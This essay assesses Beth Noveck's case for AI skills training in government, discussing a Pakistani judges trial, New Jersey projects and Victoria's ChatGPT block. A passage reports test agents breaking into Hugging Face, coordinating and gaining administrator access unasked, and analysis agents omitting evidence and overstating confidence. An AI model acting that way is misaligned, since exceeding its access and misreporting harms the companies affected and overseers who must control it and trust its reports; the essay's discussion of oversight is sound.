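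*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a large experiment that tested training in government. The experiment randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges into three groups. One group got JudgeGPT, an AI assistant built for their courts, with training on how to use it. Another got the assistant with generic training on technology and law. The third got only the generic training. The first two groups both had the assistant, so comparing them shows what the targeted training added.

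The trial covered roughly half of Pakistan's trial judges. Only about 25 percent of them had used a large language model before, according to The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs*. Those who received the targeted training were more likely to adopt the AI assistant. Judges who had both the tool and suitable training resolved 6.3 percent more cases, and their rulings didn't get noticeably worse, according to Telkom University's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Because the increase reflects the tool and the training together, it can't all be credited to the training.

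This is the best evidence that training can matter in government, but it only partly supports InnovateUS's approach. The judges learned to use one tool for one job, while InnovateUS's main course is for everyone from city clerks to budget analysts, whatever software they have. The course is more practical than a lecture on technology and law, since learners write prompts and work on their own tasks, but it is still much more general than the training that helped the judges. The trial more strongly supports combinations like New York's, in which employees take the course and practice on the assistant they will use at work, and InnovateUS's courses for particular professions.

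## Why does Noveck put skills at the center of safe AI adoption, and is she right?

Noveck argues that governments have too few people for the work they do, and that AI can help if employees know when to use it and when not to. She makes a good case that training helps protect against mistakes employees make when using AI. Her evidence that training should come before other reforms is much weaker, and training users cannot address some of the risks she acknowledges.

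### From too few inspectors to training for everyone

Noveck's argument starts with a shortage of staff. In *Written Testimony* to a Senate committee, Noveck (2024) pointed out that only nine people at the Food and Drug Administration worked in the department overseeing baby food inspections. The agency had responded late to safety violations at a baby formula factory in 2022. Hiring was unlikely to close such gaps soon, since fewer than 7 percent of federal workers were under 30 and many older ones were about to retire.

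By 2026, Noveck had made this shortage central to her account of democracy. In a June interview with Route Fifty, *Former New Jersey official argues AI could strengthen, not weaken, democratic institutions*, she said democratic institutions have declined for many reasons, but she singled out government's lack of capacity. She thinks people distrust institutions partly because the institutions don't work well enough to deserve trust.

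AI can add some of the missing capacity because it can sort through more text and records than employees can read. In New Jersey, for example, a small team uses AI to sort the thousands of comments that the state's website for businesses receives. During one tax season, the team learned this way that many people were looking for an old tax form, so it moved the answer to the front of the site.

But someone has to decide how to use the software. In her talk at the Canada School of Public Service, Noveck described an algorithm at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, that predicts which hospital patients are likely to get worse. It apparently worked well, but the hospitals still had to decide whether nurses or doctors should get the warnings, and how to fit the warnings into the working day.

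That is why she wants training for everyone. "Since we cannot hire enough AI professionals fast enough, we must create them," Noveck told the senators. She asked Congress to make AI training free and extend it from senior officials to the entire federal workforce. She held this view before InnovateUS had much evidence for it. The GovLab's *Artificial Intelligence can help us create a more efficient government* (2023) already said that every official needed a basic understanding of AI.

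Training is the only priority on both Noveck's 2024 and 2026 lists. In 2024, her other immediate priority was to open more government data. Her October 2026 essay in the *New York Times*, "How A.I. Can Be Good for Democracy", argues for supporting every public servant with AI. According to The GovLab, it calls for three investments: training the workforce, giving workers secure access to several AI models, and using government's purchasing power to build open and accountable AI.

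Other people who want government to use AI would start with different reforms. Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, testified at the same 2024 hearing. She also asked Congress to strengthen the workforce, but mainly by speeding up hiring and removing burdens on staff, according to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee Hearing* (2024). Lewis (2026), in *AI in government*, says the main barrier is "the structures and habits of government itself", such as rigid hierarchies and excessive caution about risk. An employee who finishes a course will struggle to apply it in an office where every pilot needs six signatures.

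Noveck could reply that officials who understand AI write better rules, and InnovateUS has run a workshop on writing AI policy. But that only supports training the few people who write the rules. The Observatory found that many non-users don't know whether they are allowed to use AI, which suggests that everyone else should get training together with clear rules and an approved tool. Noveck's October list is closer to this than "training first" is.

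### Are trained leaders what matters most?

Noveck told Route Fifty that "all of our data" from InnovateUS point to leaders' training as the main factor in whether people adopt new technology. If true, this would be one of InnovateUS's most useful findings.

InnovateUS doesn't appear to have published the data. Noveck gave no figures in the interview, and the public summaries of the Observatory's first report don't compare employees whose managers took a course with those whose managers didn't.

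She did add that "the staff will tell you" it depends on whether their leader understands the tools, so the claim may rest on what employees say about their bosses. Employees can see whether a manager's confusion is holding them back, but their view of the cause is still an opinion. Even a real correlation would be hard to interpret. An agency that sends its directors on an AI course has probably also bought licenses and written a policy, and either could explain why its staff use AI more.

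The claim is also hard to square with training everyone. If leaders matter most, a state with limited staff time should put its managers through the longer course for organizations before it asks every clerk to take the main one. In 2024, however, Noveck was urging Congress to shift the focus of training from senior officials toward the whole workforce. The two positions are compatible if everyone eventually gets trained, but they differ on whom to train first.

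Her best story about leadership is about New Jersey's public defender, whose office had no Wi-Fi until spring 2026. As she told it at the Canada School of Public Service, the office loaded a few dozen old legal briefs into NotebookLM, a free Google tool that answers questions using documents a user supplies. The public defender demonstrated this to the staff over lunch and asked what would make their jobs easier. They then worked with Princeton University on a tool that finds standard passages in past briefs.

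This is a persuasive example of a leader who understood enough to ask a good question. But Noveck doesn't mention anyone taking a course first, and an hour of recorded video is a poor substitute for a boss who buys employees lunch and listens to them.

In her testimony, Noveck asked Congress to require that data on the outcomes of AI training be collected and published, because nobody could evaluate the programs without it. InnovateUS should apply the same standard to the leadership claim.

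### The 693,000 children

Noveck often cites New Jersey's search for children who were entitled to a food benefit but weren't getting it. The state used AI to search its databases and found 693,000 of them. She told the Canada School of Public Service that the state had lost track of them because a child might be listed as Jack in one database and John in another, or might have moved between jurisdictions in foster care. Matching such records by hand would take far too long.

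Nothing in her accounts suggests that this depended on staff training. Searching state databases takes a small technical team with permission to use them, and that team could have done it even if no other state employee had ever used a chatbot. The example supports her claim that AI can add capacity, but not the claim that everyone needs a course.

The best defense of the example is that somebody had to realize the missing children were a data problem. Broad training might plausibly produce more people who notice such problems, including caseworkers who see the gaps first, but the example of the 693,000 children isn't evidence that it does.

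The case does show how much a system's purpose matters. If the software wrongly matches two children, the state may pay a benefit it doesn't owe. Noveck told the senators that a later review of Michigan's unemployment fraud system found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. The state garnished people's wages because of those findings. She considers predictive systems that take away benefits or liberty the most dangerous use of AI in government.

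Noveck is more favorable to prediction when it leads to an offer of help. *Why the Future of Democracy May Depend on AI*, her summary of *Reboot*, begins with a Los Angeles system that estimates who is most likely to become homeless so that caseworkers can call them. She reports that 86 percent of the people in the program keep their housing, but the program's effect depends on how many would have kept it anyway. If 80 percent of similar people stay housed without a call, the program raises the rate by 6 percentage points.

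### What the regulator did in Victoria

A child protection worker in Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft a court report entered confidential information and trusted the inaccurate result. A short course would have covered both mistakes, so the case seems to strongly support training.

In a September 2024 report, the state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, found that the worker's department had failed to take reasonable steps to protect the accuracy and security of personal information. The department had general training on privacy and security, but it hadn't taught staff how generative AI works or what its risks are. It also had no specific rules on when staff could use such tools and no technical controls to restrict access to them.

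So the regulator's findings support training, but its remedy was to restrict access. It ordered the department to block ChatGPT and a list of similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026.

Putting the block ahead of training was sensible, because a block protects every family as soon as the IT department turns it on, while training works only if caseworkers remember it when they are tired and facing a court deadline. The general privacy training hadn't prevented the incident, which is a reason not to expect too much from a module on sensitive data.

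Blocking AI tools also has limits, because it doesn't cover personal phones or teach employees to spot a misleading summary from a tool the department has approved. For work like child protection, the case supports restricting access first, then training people before restoring it. Pennsylvania takes a milder version of this approach by requiring employees to finish the course before they get a chatbot.

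### Is talk of catastrophe a distraction?

Noveck's emphasis on skills also reflects her view of which AI risks deserve attention. At the Canada School of Public Service, she showed the cover of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superhuman AI, and complained that such warnings take up "a huge amount of oxygen". She would rather people talked about using AI to govern, for example to get benefits to the hungry. When an audience member asked about AI in war, she said she didn't want to minimize the many "very major risks" and was grateful to the people working on them.

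She was harsher in Route Fifty, where she said that the people who call AI dangerous are often the people who make it, and that they give these warnings as "a distraction" from more urgent problems. She also said that AI "is not as autonomous as we are led to believe" and that managers, not AI, fire workers.

Her point about attention is fair for her audience, because a state training director can do something about a backlog of benefit claims but almost nothing about superhuman AI. Her point about motives is weaker. A warning that serves a company's interests can still be true, and many of the people giving it, including Yudkowsky and Soares, don't work for AI companies.

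On autonomy, Noveck is right about responsibility but increasingly wrong about the technology. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarizes their August findings that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

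Noveck's colleague Anirudh Dinesh of the Burnes Center wrote a reply of sorts for Reboot Democracy, which readers could easily mistake for hers. *The Halitosis of Our Times* blames the incident on "poor decisions made by humans". Dinesh notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned off many safeguards and that the agents first found Hugging Face login details in a dataset someone had exposed by accident. The title refers to an old mouthwash campaign that made bad breath sound like a disease. Dinesh thinks AI companies use words like "rogue" and "scheme" similarly to sell more of their product.

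Dinesh is right that people made the break-in possible, but that doesn't make the agents less autonomous. They found the login details, discovered further weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems and coordinated with one another. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Treating AI "like engineering", as the post recommends, should include planning for software that does things its operators never asked for.

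InnovateUS's courses couldn't have prevented this. The people running the test were professional AI developers, and a city clerk can't inspect how a model behaves inside a company's test environment. But according to MINT Research, AI agents analyzing the incident repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. This finding supports the courses, because checking AI output is a useful skill even for experts.

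Noveck knows that training has limits. In her testimony, Noveck said the risks of AI "go far beyond individual user error" and listed deliberate attacks, badly designed tools, tools that put profit ahead of the public interest, and tools that take decisions away from people. A trained employee can do something about most of these, but often not much:

| Risk | What a trained employee can do | What someone else has to do |
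|---|---|---|
| Private data in a public chatbot | Leave the data out | Provide an approved tool or block the public one |
| False or missing facts in a summary | Check it against the source | Allow enough time for checking |
| Software that wrongly flags fraud | Question individual results | Test the system and give people a way to appeal |
| A vendor that misuses government data | Report a suspicion | Write and enforce the contract |
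| An agent that exceeds its instructions | Give it less access, where possible, and report odd behavior | Contain the agent, monitor it and fix the model |

### Could training take the place of rules?

Much of the last column is expensive or politically difficult, unlike free courses, so a government could announce that it has trained 30,000 people and leave the rest for later. Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) responds to the use of AI by Elon Musk's cost-cutting team in the Trump administration. It calls for ethical frameworks "enforced by independent inspectors and backed by law", which staff training cannot provide.

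Noveck also wants measures beyond training. She told Route Fifty that the public has very little oversight of AI tools and that governments need smaller, publicly controlled models alongside commercial ones. At the Canada School of Public Service, she said states should jointly demand that AI companies protect privacy without charging extra for it. She was unhappy that a meeting of state AI leaders had invited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give the keynote.

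The objection is therefore unfair to Noveck, though it may apply to governments that take the free part of her program and ignore the rest. Training is popular partly because it requires nothing of AI companies. In the same talk, Noveck said that all 50 states had become InnovateUS partners, under both Republicans and Democrats, and that a federal alternative to private AI models was politically "a non-starter".

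A course can't settle the question of disclosure, for example. In 2024, Noveck advised public employees to label content they had made with generative AI. By 2026, she was telling the Canadian audience that newer policies no longer require this, because AI is now in every email program, and that disclosure matters most when AI is involved in a decision. The change is reasonable, but someone who loses a benefit after an AI recommendation needs a legal right to know about that recommendation, whatever the caseworker learned in training.

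### Better administration and better democracy

The sharpest criticism of *Reboot* is that it addresses the wrong problem. *Can AI save democracy?*, Alpert's (2026) review in the Australian magazine *Inside Story*, recommends the book to city administrators but calls Noveck's optimism about technology "politically naive". Alpert thinks democracy is suffering from a crisis of trust, which better information processing won't fix. A better bus route chosen by an algorithm "is still a bus route nobody asked for", because people need to feel that officials made decisions with them.

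Noveck responds that AI can help officials consult residents. After the 2025 Los Angeles wildfires, California collected more than 1,300 comments from residents, according to The GovLab. AI helped turn the comments into 19 policy options, which residents then debated and ranked, and the results went into a five-part recovery plan. Because residents took part in the decision, the process partly meets Alpert's standard.

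Alpert also objects to a passage near the end of the book that imagines AI avatars of voters and representatives debating the country's direction. Whatever Noveck meant by it, she rejected a very similar idea a month after the review, when she and José Marti criticized Habermolt, an experimental project in which AI agents deliberate and vote on people's behalf. According to The GovLab, they argued that democracy depends on people governing together and that representing someone takes more than predicting their preferences.

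Still, Alpert has a point about power, because officials choose which questions to put to the public and can ignore the answers. They also increasingly read an AI summary instead of the comments, and another GovLab post acknowledges that such summaries are never neutral. Even if a course teaches a planner to run a good consultation, the mayor may not act on the result.

Skills can also serve bad ends. At the Canada School of Public Service, Noveck criticized the Trump administration for using AI to find government grants containing words it disliked and then cutting those grants. Better training might only have helped officials do this faster. An audience member asked what would keep leaders honest, since ordinary public servants don't choose the programs or the vendors. Noveck said AI could free procurement staff to ask harder questions, but she conceded that this assumes "the intent to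 do things well in the first place". Schneier on Security looks to elections and public scrutiny of government AI use to secure that intent.
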